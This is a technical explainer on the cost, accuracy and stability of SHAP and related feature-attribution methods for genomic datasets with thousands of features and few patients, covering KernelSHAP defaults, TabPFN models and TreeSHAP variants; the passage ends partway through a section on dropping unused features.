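# SHAP and other post-hoc feature attribution methods on data with thousands of features and few samples

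## What feature attribution computes, and what changes when features outnumber samples

Feature attribution methods explain a machine learning model's prediction by giving each input feature a number for how much it contributed. Post-hoc methods do this after training, so they work on models too complicated to read directly, such as a neural network or an ensemble of a few hundred decision trees. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit.

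SHAP is easiest to trust on data with many samples and few features. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated SHAP on medical datasets, the narrowest with 14,407 people and 79 features and the widest with 147,000 hospital procedures and 2,185 features. Genetic datasets usually have far more features than samples, because a laboratory can measure thousands of things about one patient, but patients are scarce and expensive to study. Such data are called wide, or high-dimensional, low-sample-size.

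### Two wide datasets, and what people want from them

The classic example is *Molecular Classification of Cancer* (Golub, Slonim and colleagues, 1999), which used gene activity to distinguish acute lymphoblastic leukemia (ALL) from acute myeloid leukemia (AML). The two need different chemotherapy, and at the time no single test could tell them apart. The team built their classifier on 38 bone marrow samples and tested it on 34 new samples, ten of them from blood. Researchers now usually pool the two groups into one table of 72 patients, 47 with ALL and 25 with AML. The table has 7,129 columns, one for each probe on the chip, or 99 features per patient. *Gene Features Selection for Three-Class Disease Classification* explains that these probes covered 6,817 human genes.

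The classifier used the 50 genes that best separated the two types in the first 38 samples. It made a confident call on 29 of the 34 new samples and got all 29 right. Classifiers with anywhere from 10 to 200 genes were also 100% accurate, so accuracy gives little help in deciding which genes matter or where a list of important genes should stop.

Newer datasets are even wider. *TabPFN-Wide* (Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues, 2025) uses one with 60,664 features for 247 patients with low-grade glioma, a brain tumor, or about 246 features per patient. The features are 14,260 measurements of gene expression, 21,104 of gene copy number, 24,979 of methylation (chemical tags on DNA) and 321 of micro-RNA.

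People who rank the features in such a table often care more about the list than the predictions. The list from Golub's team included genes whose proteins doctors already used to tell the two cell lineages apart, and the gene for topoisomerase II, the main target of the leukemia drug etoposide. The team took this as a sign that such lists could offer insight into how a cancer arises and which drugs might work against it. Testing the candidates in a laboratory is expensive, so Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, judge rankings of the Golub genes only by their top 1 to 15 places. Fifteen places are about 0.2% of the columns, so a method can score the other 99.8% well and still lead researchers to test the wrong genes.

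### The Shapley value

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Shapley value with the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. The Shapley value pays each employee the average amount by which profit rises when that person joins a group. In SHAP, the employees are features and the profit is the model's prediction for one sample.

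Let $D$ be the set of all $p$ features. A coalition $S$ is a subset of features that we treat as known while the others are missing, and $v(S)$ is the model's prediction given only that coalition. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ joins coalition $S$. The fraction in front looks arbitrary, but it has a simple meaning. Imagine revealing the features one at a time, in a random order. The fraction is the chance that the features in $S$, and no others, come before feature $i$. The same value is therefore a plain average over all $p!$ orderings:

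$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{p!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(B_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(B_i^{\pi})\bigr],$$

where $B_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the ordering $\pi$.

Two features are enough to show why the order matters. Take an invented model that gives a patient's probability of AML from two genes, each either low (0) or high (1):

$$f(a,b)=0.2+0.1a+0.3b+0.3ab.$$

The last term is an interaction, which adds to the prediction only when both genes are high. For a patient with both genes high, the prediction to be explained is 0.9. If a "missing" gene is given the value 0, the prediction is 0.2 with neither gene known, 0.3 with only gene A known, and 0.5 with only gene B known.

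| Ordering | Change from gene A | Change from gene B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B, then A | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Whichever gene comes second is credited with the whole interaction, so averaging over the orderings splits it equally, 0.15 to each. The two SHAP values add up to 0.7, the difference between the starting prediction of 0.2 and the final prediction of 0.9. SHAP values always add up this way, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with this property that also meet two other conditions. These are that a missing feature gets no credit, and that a feature's score never falls when the model changes to make that feature's contribution larger.

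Two genes form four coalitions to evaluate, and $p$ genes form $2^p$. With thousands of features, software therefore has to estimate the Shapley values or use the model's structure to avoid evaluating every coalition.

### What "missing" means

Most models cannot make a prediction from a row with blanks in it. The usual remedy is to fill the blanks with values from real samples, which together form the reference set, also called the background set. To work out $v(S)$, the software keeps the patient's own values for the features in $S$, copies the remaining values from one reference sample, and runs the model on this composite. It repeats the step for every sample in the reference set $E$ and averages:

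$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x'\in E} f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S}).$$

Here $x$ is the patient whose prediction we want to explain, $x'$ is a reference sample, and $\bar S$ is the set of features outside the coalition.

A SHAP value is therefore always relative to the reference patients used. The table above used a single reference patient with both genes low. We can add a second, with gene A low and gene B high. Our patient differs from this one only in gene A, so in this comparison A gets a value of 0.4 and B gets zero. Averaging over the two reference patients gives 0.325 for gene A and 0.225 for gene B. Gene A now has a larger value than gene B, reversing the earlier order, although neither the model nor the patient has changed.

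The composites can also be unrealistic. If two genes always rise and fall together in real patients, the software will still build patients in whom one is high and the other low, and run the model on them. Lundberg and Lee's original definition avoids this by setting $v(S)$ to the model's average prediction among samples that share the patient's known values. But in a table of 72 patients and thousands of continuous measurements, practically nobody shares them, so this version requires a further model to estimate plausible values for the missing features. It can also give credit to features the model does not use, which some people dislike. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that does not use body mass index, yet that feature gets a high score because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model does use. Filling in from a reference set is much simpler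 and gives no credit to unused features.

### From one patient to a ranking

So far each score belongs to one prediction. To get a global ranking, analysts compute SHAP values for many samples, drop the signs, and average:

$$I_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_j(x_k)\bigr|.$$

Because the global score averages absolute values, a gene that pushes half the patients towards AML and the other half towards ALL doesn't average out to zero. But Lundberg and colleagues point out that a feature with a low global score can be extremely important for a few individuals. Suppose one gene moves the prediction by 0.4 in three of the 72 leukemia patients and has no effect in the rest. Its score is about 0.017, so it ranks below a gene that moves every prediction by 0.02.

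People often confuse this procedure with permutation importance, partly because the literature calls SHAP's orderings of features "permutations". Permutation importance instead shuffles one feature's values across the samples and measures how much accuracy the model loses. That requires the true diagnoses, whereas SHAP uses only the model's predictions. The two methods can give very different results on wide data. Suppose a model relies on an irrelevant probe that happened to separate the training patients. Changing the probe's value changes the predictions, so the probe gets large SHAP values. Shuffling its values among new patients will barely change accuracy on average, because the probe didn't help predict their diagnoses.

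LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is another common post-hoc attribution method. It makes many slightly altered copies of one sample, records the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to those predictions. The linear model's coefficients are the feature scores.

Gradient-based methods use the slope of the model's output with respect to each input, so they suit neural networks but do not apply directly to decision trees. The best known, Integrated Gradients, adds up those slopes along a path from a baseline input to the actual one (see the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey, 2026).

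### Three questions about a ranking

"Can we trust this ranking?" runs together three questions which have different answers:

1. Does the score describe this model correctly?
2. Would another fit give the same ranking?
3. Are the top features truly related to the outcome?

Whether a SHAP score describes the model depends partly on how accurately the score is computed. Each feature has one correct SHAP value for a given model, sample and reference set, and an estimate based on too few feature orderings will miss it. Sampling more orderings brings the estimate closer, but it can't make up for a poorly chosen reference set, because the estimate then approaches the correct value for a slightly different comparison.

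Even when attribution scores are computed exactly, the feature ranking they produce can change from one trained model to another. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a test of 50 models trained on breast cancer data. Two of the features, the worst perimeter and the worst area of a tumor's cell nuclei, have a correlation of 0.98, and their order in the SHAP ranking flipped 48% of the time. Each ranking was faithful to its own model. Someone who trained only one model would have seen a clear order and had no reason to doubt it.

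Reproducibility also doesn't show that the features are related to the disease. Golub and colleagues checked for chance findings by shuffling the diagnoses among their 38 training patients and counting how many genes still appeared to separate the two groups. With the real diagnoses, 709 genes passed a given threshold for being more active in ALL, compared with a median of 173 when the diagnoses were shuffled. The real signal was strong, but chance alone could easily produce enough genes to fill a list of fifteen.

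In the same paper, the team also looked for genes that predicted response to chemotherapy in 15 adults with AML. The signal was weak, with no striking excess of correlated genes and classifiers that were not very accurate. *HOXA9* ranked first among 6,817 genes, but a ranking puts some gene first even when the signal is weak. Laboratory work had already linked *HOXA9* to leukemia, so the finding may well have been real, but the ranking alone could not have shown that. The team called for larger studies.

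A ranking can also be stable because it reflects how the samples were taken rather than the disease. Golub's team warned that biopsies of solid tumors might differ in how much surrounding tissue they contain. Grouping tumors by gene activity could then sort them by this contamination, producing groups that were "real and reproducible" but of no medical interest. A list of top genes could reflect contamination in the same way. Even a gene that is genuinely associated with a disease need not cause it. Sarpong and Commey note that most attribution methods measure association, and that reading the scores as causal effects requires assumptions that researchers rarely state.

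### The claim under test

Kolberg and colleagues built TabPFN-Wide by taking an existing neural network for tables and training it further on artificial wide tables, so that it can handle more than 30,000 features at once. They say they wanted a different way to measure feature importance because common post-hoc methods are unreliable on wide data, and they cite a 2022 paper by Bordt and colleagues for this. They add that SHAP is computationally demanding, because it has to compute scores for each variable many times over many permutations, and that small samples make the results less stable. People usually reduce the computation by discarding most of the features first, but Kolberg and colleagues object that this may remove relevant ones.

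This motivates their design, but they do not test it. They read importance from the network's attention weights, which govern how strongly the network links each feature to the label. On artificial data with known answers, they compare those weights with a random forest's built-in importance scores, but not with SHAP.

Describing SHAP as a "permutation-based testing" approach is accurate only in the sense that some SHAP estimators sample orderings of the features. SHAP does not shuffle columns to measure lost accuracy, and it is not a significance test. For tree models, Lundberg and colleagues compute the values exactly without sampling any orderings, so the complaint about computation depends heavily on the type of model. The complaint about stability concerns what happens when the model is refitted, which a faster algorithm would not fix. "Unreliable" is the hardest of the three complaints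 to assess, because it could mean a wrong description of the model, a ranking that changes with the next fit, or a list of genes that have nothing to do with the disease.

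## What SHAP costs when the model is a black box

SHAP's running time depends on how much of the model's internal structure the software can access. For a tree-based model, the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the structure of the trees and is fast. With a black box, the software can only supply a row of feature values and get back a prediction. It must compute SHAP values by running the model on a great many composite rows, each combining feature values from a patient and a reference sample. We can estimate the running time by counting those rows.

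### Counting the predictions

Computing exact SHAP values by running the model on all $2^p$ coalitions of $p$ features is possible for twenty features (about a million coalitions) but already hard for thirty (about a billion). For the 7,129 probes in the Golub leukemia data, the number of coalitions has 2,147 digits, which makes this impossible.

Sampling orderings is much cheaper. The software reveals one patient's features in a random order and runs the model after each step. One pass uses $p+1$ coalitions, counting the empty one at the start, and gives every feature one contribution. The software repeats this for $K$ orderings and averages the contributions. Each coalition is itself an average over $B$ reference samples, and there are $n$ patients to explain, so the total number of row predictions is about

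$$K\times(p+1)\times B\times n.$$

With modest settings of ten orderings and 50 reference samples, explaining the predictions for the 72 leukemia patients takes 10 × 7,130 × 50 × 72, or about 257 million, row predictions. The glioma data, with 247 patients and 60,664 features, need about 7.5 billion.

| Method | Data | Row predictions | At a million rows a second | At a thousand rows a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
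| SHAP, 10 orderings | Leukemia | 257 million | 4 minutes | 3 days |
| SHAP, 10 orderings | Glioma | 7.5 billion | 2 hours | 87 days |
| Permutation importance, 10 repeats | Leukemia | 5 million | 5 seconds | 1.4 hours |
| Permutation importance, 10 repeats | Glioma | 150 million | 2.5 minutes | 42 hours |

Permutation importance is about fifty times cheaper because it has no reference set to average over, but it answers a different question from SHAP.

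SHAP's running time depends as much on the speed of the model as on the number of rows and features in the data. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) reports that SHAP took about 36 times longer on a forest of 500 trees than on a small neural network.

The computation grows only in proportion to the number of features, and having few patients reduces it. At the same settings, the medical dataset with 14,407 people and only 79 features would need 576 million row predictions, more than twice as many as the leukemia data. Kolberg and colleagues' complaint that SHAP is too demanding for wide data therefore holds only when the model is slow or the table is extremely wide.

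Very wide rows slow the model down, however. A row of 60,664 numbers takes up about half a megabyte, so processing a million rows a second would mean moving 485 gigabytes a second, several times what a desktop computer's memory can supply. The two-hour estimate in the table is therefore optimistic.

We can also avoid much of the factor $B$ by drawing one of the 50 reference samples at random for each ordering, instead of running the ordering against all of them. Fifty orderings then require about 26 million row predictions on the leukemia data, a tenth of the earlier figure. Each contribution is noisier because the reference sample now changes along with the ordering.

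### How much error ten orderings leave

Ten orderings give each feature only ten contributions per patient, and their average will miss the true SHAP value by some amount. If a feature's contributions have a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$ across orderings, the standard error of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

*Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also states that halving the error takes four times as many predictions.

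The noise comes from interactions between features. If a feature's effect never depends on the other features, it contributes the same amount in every ordering, so one ordering gives its exact value. In the invented two-gene model, the correct values are 0.25 for gene A and 0.45 for gene B, but using only the ordering "B, then A" gives 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B, which reverses their ranking. With ten random orderings, the chance of reversing the ranking falls to about 1%.

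Small SHAP values are much harder to estimate than large ones. Suppose that in a wide model a strong gene has a SHAP value of 0.05 and a weak gene has a value of 0.0002, and that the contributions of both have a standard deviation of 0.003. After ten orderings the standard error is about 0.001 for each. That is 2% of the strong gene's value, but nearly five times the weak gene's value. Getting the error down to half the weak gene's value would take 900 orderings, or 23 billion row predictions on the leukemia data. (Real weak genes may well vary less across orderings than strong ones, which would make the contrast milder.)

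The global ranking averages the absolute values of each gene's estimates over patients. This removes most of the noise for the strong gene, because its estimates almost never have the wrong sign. Over 72 patients, the error in its score of 0.05 falls to about 0.0001. But positive and negative errors in a weak gene's estimates can't cancel once we take absolute values. The weak gene in this example would get a global score of about 0.0008, four times too high, however many patients we averaged over. A wide table may have thousands of such genes, and their order in the ranking will be mostly noise.

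Finding only the top 15 genes takes far fewer predictions than scoring every gene precisely, because a few strong genes stand out after a handful of orderings. The billions of extra predictions would go toward ranking genes that nobody will test. But if the 15th and 16th genes differ by less than the error in their scores, only more orderings can separate them.

### KernelSHAP and its defaults

KernelSHAP, the best-known estimator for black boxes, does not use orderings. It looks for $p$ scores that reproduce the model's predictions by simple addition. For any coalition $S$, the scores of the features in $S$ should add up to the change in the prediction from $v(\emptyset)$ to $v(S)$. When features interact, no set of scores can achieve this for every coalition, so KernelSHAP minimizes the weighted squared misfit:

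$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{\emptyset\neq S\subsetneq D} w(|S|)\Bigl[v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2,\qquad w(s)=\frac{p-1}{\binom{p}{s}\,s\,(p-s)}.$$

It also requires all $p$ scores to add up to $v(D)-v(\emptyset)$. With these weights and every coalition included, the solution is exactly the Shapley values.

In the two-gene model, gene A alone raises the prediction by 0.1 and gene B alone raises it by 0.3, but the two scores have to add up to 0.7. The two coalitions have equal weight, so the best fit splits the remaining 0.3 evenly, giving scores of 0.25 and 0.45 as before.

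Using every coalition would again require $2^p$ evaluations, so KernelSHAP samples some of them and fits the regression to those. This uses predictions efficiently because each coalition involves many features. But the regression has to estimate $p$ scores, and their fixed total removes only one unknown, so it needs at least $p-1$ independent equations. With fewer, infinitely many sets of scores fit the sampled predictions equally well.

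The standard way to solve the regression builds a $p\times p$ matrix. At eight bytes per number, the matrix takes about 0.4 GB of memory for the leukemia data and 29 GB for the glioma data. Computing time is a bigger problem. Musco and Witter (2024) say in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* that solving the regression with $m$ coalitions takes on the order of $mp^2$ operations, and note that iterative methods can reduce this.

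By default, the SHAP library uses $2p+2{,}048$ coalitions for each prediction it explains, according to its documentation. The GPU version from RAPIDS has the same default. This gives 16,306 coalitions for the leukemia data and 123,376 for the glioma data. With 50 reference samples, the leukemia data would need 59 million row predictions and the glioma data 1.5 billion, far fewer than ten orderings would require. A model that processes a million rows a second would finish the glioma predictions in 25 minutes. Solving the regressions for all 247 glioma patients would then take more than a day on a machine that does a trillion operations a second, unless the software used the same coalitions for every patient and so did most of the computation only once.

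The default number of coalitions is also barely large enough. The library draws coalitions in complementary pairs, so whenever it samples some features as known, it also samples the coalition of all the others. Because the scores must add up to a fixed total, the sum for one coalition determines the sum for the other, and each pair supplies only one equation. The 16,306 coalitions therefore give about 8,153 equations for 7,128 unknowns. At the default setting, a table with 20 features has about 55 equations for each unknown, the leukemia data have 1.14, and the glioma data have 1.02. A regression that close to the minimum magnifies whatever part of the predictions the scores can't fit. Musco and Witter's experiments used 5 to 160 coalitions per feature, and anyone with wide data should probably set the number by hand to at least five per feature.

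Another default affects the ranking even more. Tessl's documentation for version 0.48 of the SHAP library lists "num_features(10)" as KernelSHAP's default regularization. KernelSHAP then picks ten features for each patient, gives all the others a score of zero, and fits the final regression to the ten. Across 72 leukemia patients, at most 720 of the 7,129 probes can get a nonzero score, so at least 6,409 tie for last place. The ten scores include credit that belongs to thousands of other features, but they still add up to the full difference in the prediction, so checking the total won't reveal the problem.

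This may be acceptable for explaining one prediction to a doctor, but it is a poor basis for a global ranking because a gene that ranks eleventh for every patient gets a score of zero. According to the guide to Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, a wrapper around the same library, setting the option to 0 or False turns the selection off. The regression then has thousands of unknowns again and needs the memory and sample size described above.

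### Better ways to choose orderings and coalitions

The easiest improvement is to use every ordering twice, forwards and backwards. Gene A then comes before gene B in one ordering and after it in the other, so the pair splits any two-gene interaction equally, just as the Shapley value does. In the two-gene model, a single pair gives the exact answer. Interactions among three or more genes still leave some error. Fan and colleagues use these reversed pairs to score the neurons in a network, and cite earlier work showing that the pairs reduce the error most when there are few orderings.

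Covert and Lee, in *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020), proposed the complementary pairs that KernelSHAP now uses. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that these pairs lower the variance. Each pair of coalitions counts as only one equation, but averaging the two results cancels every two-way interaction, which makes that equation much cleaner. In tests by Musco and Witter, pairing cut the squared error to about a quarter or less at every sample size they tried.

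Musco and Witter also changed which coalitions to sample. KernelSHAP favors coalitions in which almost none or almost all of the features are known. Their method, Leverage SHAP, picks a size from 1 to $p-1$ with equal probability, then picks a random coalition of that size. This rule is based on leverage scores, a standard measure of how much one row can influence a regression. They tested the method on tree models, for which TreeSHAP gives exact SHAP values, and measured error as the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of the squared exact values. On average, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP. On a dataset about crime in American communities, with ten coalitions per feature, the mean error fell from 0.023 to 0.014.

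That crime dataset was the widest of their eight, with about a hundred features. There is also a mathematical guarantee that, at any width, the number of coalitions needed for a given accuracy grows roughly as $p\log p$. *Adalina* (2026) reduces this to growth proportional to $p$. These guarantees are good reasons to expect the gains to carry over to thousands of features, though Musco and Witter's experiments don't test this.

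A small total error can leave most of the ranking unreliable. If fifty genes share all the credit equally, and a total squared error of 1% of the total squared value is spread evenly over the 7,129 leukemia probes, each score is off by about 0.8% of a top gene's value. That hardly matters for the fifty, but genes whose true values are smaller than this error can't be ranked reliably.

Because KernelSHAP samples coalitions at random, two runs on the same model and patient can also give different attributions. Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, in *Shaping Up SHAP* (2024), ran it 20 times on one row of a dry bean dataset, with 200 coalitions each time. Of the features that appeared in any explanation, 74% appeared in all 20.

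Kelodjou and colleagues traced this to how the library samples coalitions. Layer 1 contains the coalitions with exactly one feature known or exactly one missing, layer 2 contains those with two known or two missing, and so on. With 15 features and a sample of 1,200 coalitions, the library includes all 240 coalitions in layers 1 and 2, then draws the other 960 at random from all the remaining layers. Their version, ST-SHAP, also includes all 910 coalitions in layer 3 and draws only the last 50 at random, all from layer 4. If the user asks for exactly 30 or 240 coalitions, nothing is drawn at random, so every run gives the same result.

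This fix helps little on wide data. For the leukemia probes, layer 1 has 14,258 coalitions and layer 2 has about 51 million, so only layer 1 is realistic to complete. The library's default would not complete even layer 1. The library lists a layer in full only when random sampling would be expected to reach each of its coalitions at least once, and only about 1,700 of the 16,306 draws would fall in layer 1. Every run therefore uses a new random sample.

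Kelodjou and colleagues also propose layer 1 alone as an attribution method. This amounts to averaging a feature's contributions when it comes first and when it comes last, then shifting all the scores by the same amount so that they add up correctly. It would take 51 million row predictions on the leukemia data, a fifth as many as ten orderings require, and would give the same answer every time. But it leaves out the 7,127 positions in between, so its scores can be quite different from SHAP values where many genes interact.

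Work on sampling continues, mostly on datasets with an ordinary number of features. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, combine leverage scores with a different formula for the Shapley value, and their widest dataset has 121 features. They train a new model for every coalition, so they want to use as few coalitions as possible. They accept scores that differ somewhat from Shapley values because they give extra weight to very small and very large coalitions. They defend this by measuring how much performance drops when a model is retrained without the top-ranked features. They could compute exact Shapley values in four settings, and the exact ranking did best on this test in only one of them. If that holds more widely, computing SHAP values more precisely has limited use.

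### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs, is the best-known tabular foundation model. These models are neural networks that learn from a huge number of tables, in TabPFN's case artificial ones, and can then make predictions on a new table without further training. The user supplies labeled training rows and the rows to predict, and the network processes them all in one pass.

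Tabular foundation models are attractive for wide data. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports the best overall score on six classification tasks, most of them biomedical, with 102 to 322 samples and 1,117 to 22,215 features. But these models are slow to explain, because each call normally reprocesses the whole training table. In *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), KernelSHAP took between 3.5 and 4,016 seconds to explain 50 test rows for one such model, using 150 reference rows.

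Recent versions of TabPFN can avoid the repetition. Only the composite rows change during the SHAP computation, so TabPFN can process the training rows once and cache the results. TabPFN connects to shapiq, a library for Shapley values, and Prior Labs found that caching made the computation up to 120 times faster. With 200,000 training rows and 500 features, it took 1.08 seconds per test row using 1,024 coalitions, only about two per feature.

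Caching saves less time on wide data, because processing 72 training rows takes little work and the software can do it once for a large batch of composites. Most of the computing time goes to the composites themselves. On an H100, a high-end GPU, cached predictions with TabPFN-3 took between 0.1 and 3 milliseconds per row in tests with 10 or 100 features. Those times are for a single estimator, meaning one pass of the network over one version of the table. TabPFN averages the predictions of several estimators, and Prior Labs used 32 for its best result on wide data. Even at 0.1 milliseconds per row, the 257 million row predictions for the leukemia data would take about nine and a half days with 32 estimators.

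The newest version, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026), is somewhat better suited to the job. It raises the recommended limit to 6,000 features, from 500 in version 2 and 2,000 in version 2.5. It also keeps the cache and matches TabPFN-3's cached speed on a single test row. A smaller variant, TabPFN-3.5-Fast, is about three times faster. Prior Labs had validated TabPFN-3 on up to 20,000 features for tables of no more than 1,000 rows, which would cover the leukemia data. The glioma data have too many features for any of these versions.

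A model's feature limit can also distort its SHAP ranking. Each TabPFN-3 estimator takes at most 200 columns by default. *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (2026) explains that the software adds estimators so that every column appears in at least one, but stops at 32, which is enough for 6,400 columns. That would leave out 729 probes in the leukemia data and about 54,000 features in the glioma data. A random shuffle decides which features are omitted, and any method that explains this model will give them a score at or near zero. A reader could easily take those scores as evidence that the genes don't matter.

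When many genes carry similar information, a model can miss most of them and still predict accurately, so good predictions don't show that the model used every feature. TabPFN-3 did well on the benchmark whose widest dataset has 22,215 features, although 32 estimators with 200 columns each can cover less than a third of them.

A model that takes in every feature at once, such as TabPFN-Wide, avoids this problem but takes even more computation to explain with SHAP, so the complaint about computation is fully justified here. If the model handled 100 rows a second, ten orderings on the glioma data would take 2.4 years. That speed is assumed, but it is not pessimistic for 60,664 features. Kolberg and colleagues instead use the model's attention weights, which its ordinary pass over the data produces with almost no extra computation. They acknowledge that researchers dispute whether attention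 weights measure importance, and that in language models these weights are often noisy and can emphasize irrelevant words.

Another approach is to build the explanation into the model. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* introduces ShapPFN, a network that learns to produce SHAP values along with its predictions. It took under 0.2 seconds to produce them, while KernelSHAP took up to 4,016 seconds. ShapPFN was less accurate than the full TabPFN v2, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.848 compared with 0.872 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A similar small network without the SHAP training also scored 0.848.

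Users who want to keep the stronger model can instead train a faster copy of it. Prior Labs supplies a tool that distills TabPFN-3 into a small neural network or an ensemble of trees for a particular dataset, and says the copy keeps most of the accuracy. The copy processes a row in less than a millisecond on an ordinary processor, and an ensemble of trees is no longer a black box, so TreeSHAP can explain it. However, the resulting scores describe the copy, which may rely on different genes than the original even when their predictions are nearly the same.

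## Faster calculation from the structure of the model

### Linear models

A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. Changing one feature therefore changes the prediction by the same amount whatever the other features are, so a feature makes the same contribution in every ordering. Chen and colleagues give its SHAP value as

$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\mu_i),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the coefficient, $x_i$ is the patient's value and $\mu_i$ is the feature's mean over the reference set. A gene with a coefficient of 0.4, measured at 5 in a patient when the mean is 3, gets 0.8. The 72 leukemia patients need about half a million multiplications, which a laptop finishes in milliseconds. A larger reference set adds almost nothing, because only its mean matters.

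For logistic regression, the usual linear model for a diagnosis, the formula is exact for the log-odds but not for the probability. Sharing credit among correlated genes is much harder, even with a linear model. Chen and colleagues describe a method for this that assumes the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. On the leukemia data, it would have to estimate correlations for 25 million pairs of genes from 72 patients.

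### TreeSHAP on a small tree

A decision tree checks one feature at a time, for example whether gene A is high, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. We can write the earlier two-gene model as a tree that checks gene A and then gene B. As before, the patient has both genes high and the reference patient has both low.

A composite of the patient and the reference patient follows the patient's branch where a gene is known and the reference patient's branch where it is missing. Each leaf therefore corresponds to one combination of known and missing genes, and we can calculate its contribution to the SHAP values separately.

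| Leaf | Prediction | Composite ends here when | Gene A | Gene B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A high, B high | 0.9 | Both known | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| A high, B low | 0.3 | Only A known | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| A low, B high | 0.5 | Only B known | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| A low, B low | 0.2 | Both missing | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| **Sum (SHAP value)** | | | **0.25** | **0.45** |

The sums match the values we got by averaging over orderings. Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, prove the general rule. Suppose a composite reaches a leaf with prediction $w$ only when $a$ particular features are known and $b$ others are missing. Each of the $a$ features gets the first amount below, and each of the $b$ features gets the second:

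$$+\,w\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\,w\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}.$$

The fractions are probabilities. If we reveal the features in a random order, the first fraction is the chance that a given feature brings the composite to the leaf, and the second is the chance that a given feature takes it away again.

The other 7,127 genes never enter the calculation because the tree doesn't split on them, so revealing their values can't move the composite to another leaf. TreeSHAP's running time therefore does not depend on $p$.

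### What TreeSHAP costs

The original version of TreeSHAP does not use a reference set. When the tree asks about a missing gene, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training patients who took it. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, the 2018 paper that introduced it, explains that the algorithm tracks what proportion of the coalitions of each size flows down each branch, so it never has to list them. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, the number of steps per patient is roughly

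$$T\times L\times D^2.$$

For 100 trees, each with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, the calculation takes about 230,000 steps per patient, or 17 million for all 72 patients. The number of features affects only memory use, because one score is stored for each feature.

The version with a reference set repeats the leaf calculation for every reference sample. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, give its complexity as $T\times L\times|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of reference samples. With 50 reference samples, explaining the 72 patients takes 23 million steps. Some descriptions include another factor of $D$, which would make it 138 million. Treating the same trees as a black box, with ten orderings, would take 257 million row predictions of about 600 split tests each. That is 154 billion steps, and the result would still contain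 sampling error.

Even these small figures are probably too high for wide data, because every leaf must contain at least one training patient. A tree trained on 72 patients can't have more than 72 leaves, and most have far fewer. Explaining a thousand refits of the model would take about 17 billion steps, or well under a minute on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to train them.

Recent faster algorithms mainly help with large datasets. In *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) explained 3 million rows against 5 million reference rows in 162 seconds, and estimated that the SHAP library would have needed eight years. Their method counts how many reference samples follow each pattern of branches instead of pairing every row with every reference sample. With 72 patients and 50 reference samples there are only 3,600 pairs, and they warn that the method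 may be slower than the SHAP library on small datasets.

Two 2026 papers deal with deep trees, which small samples rarely produce. *WOODELF-HD* extends Nadel and Wettenstein's method to trees up to 21 levels deep. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* speeds up the version without a reference set by a factor of up to 10.6 on a CPU, and its running time barely depends on depth.

### Which version of TreeSHAP to use

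Path-dependent TreeSHAP, the version without a reference set, is flawed because the order of a tree's splits can change how features rank. Suppose the two-gene tree had ten training patients: four with both genes high, four with both low, and one of each mixed type. For a patient with both genes high, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives 0.23 to gene A and 0.15 to gene B. If we rearrange the tree to split on gene B first, every prediction stays the same, but gene A now gets 0.08 and gene B gets 0.30.

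Using the ten patients as a reference set gives 0.14 and 0.24 for both trees. Filom and colleagues constructed a similar pair of trees and showed that more training data does not remove the discrepancy. The reference-set version is therefore the safer choice for ranking genes, and it takes about as much computation on wide data.

Users have to request the reference-set version, however. The built-in SHAP option in XGBoost, a popular library for tree ensembles, computes the path-dependent version. The SHAP library uses the reference-set version when the user supplies reference samples, but Nadel and Wettenstein found that it used only the first 100 rows. That would leave out 147 of the 247 glioma patients. If the rows were sorted by diagnosis, the reference set could lack one diagnosis.

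### Dropping features the model never uses

With a reference set, features the model doesn't use get a score of zero, and we can leave them out of the calculation without changing the other scores. If we remove the unused features from a random ordering of all the features, we get a random ordering of the used ones, and the features we removed never changed the prediction.

The same result follows from the weights in the Shapley formula. A coalition of $s$ used features can appear with or without a given unused feature, and the two weights add up to the weight it would have if that feature didn't exist:

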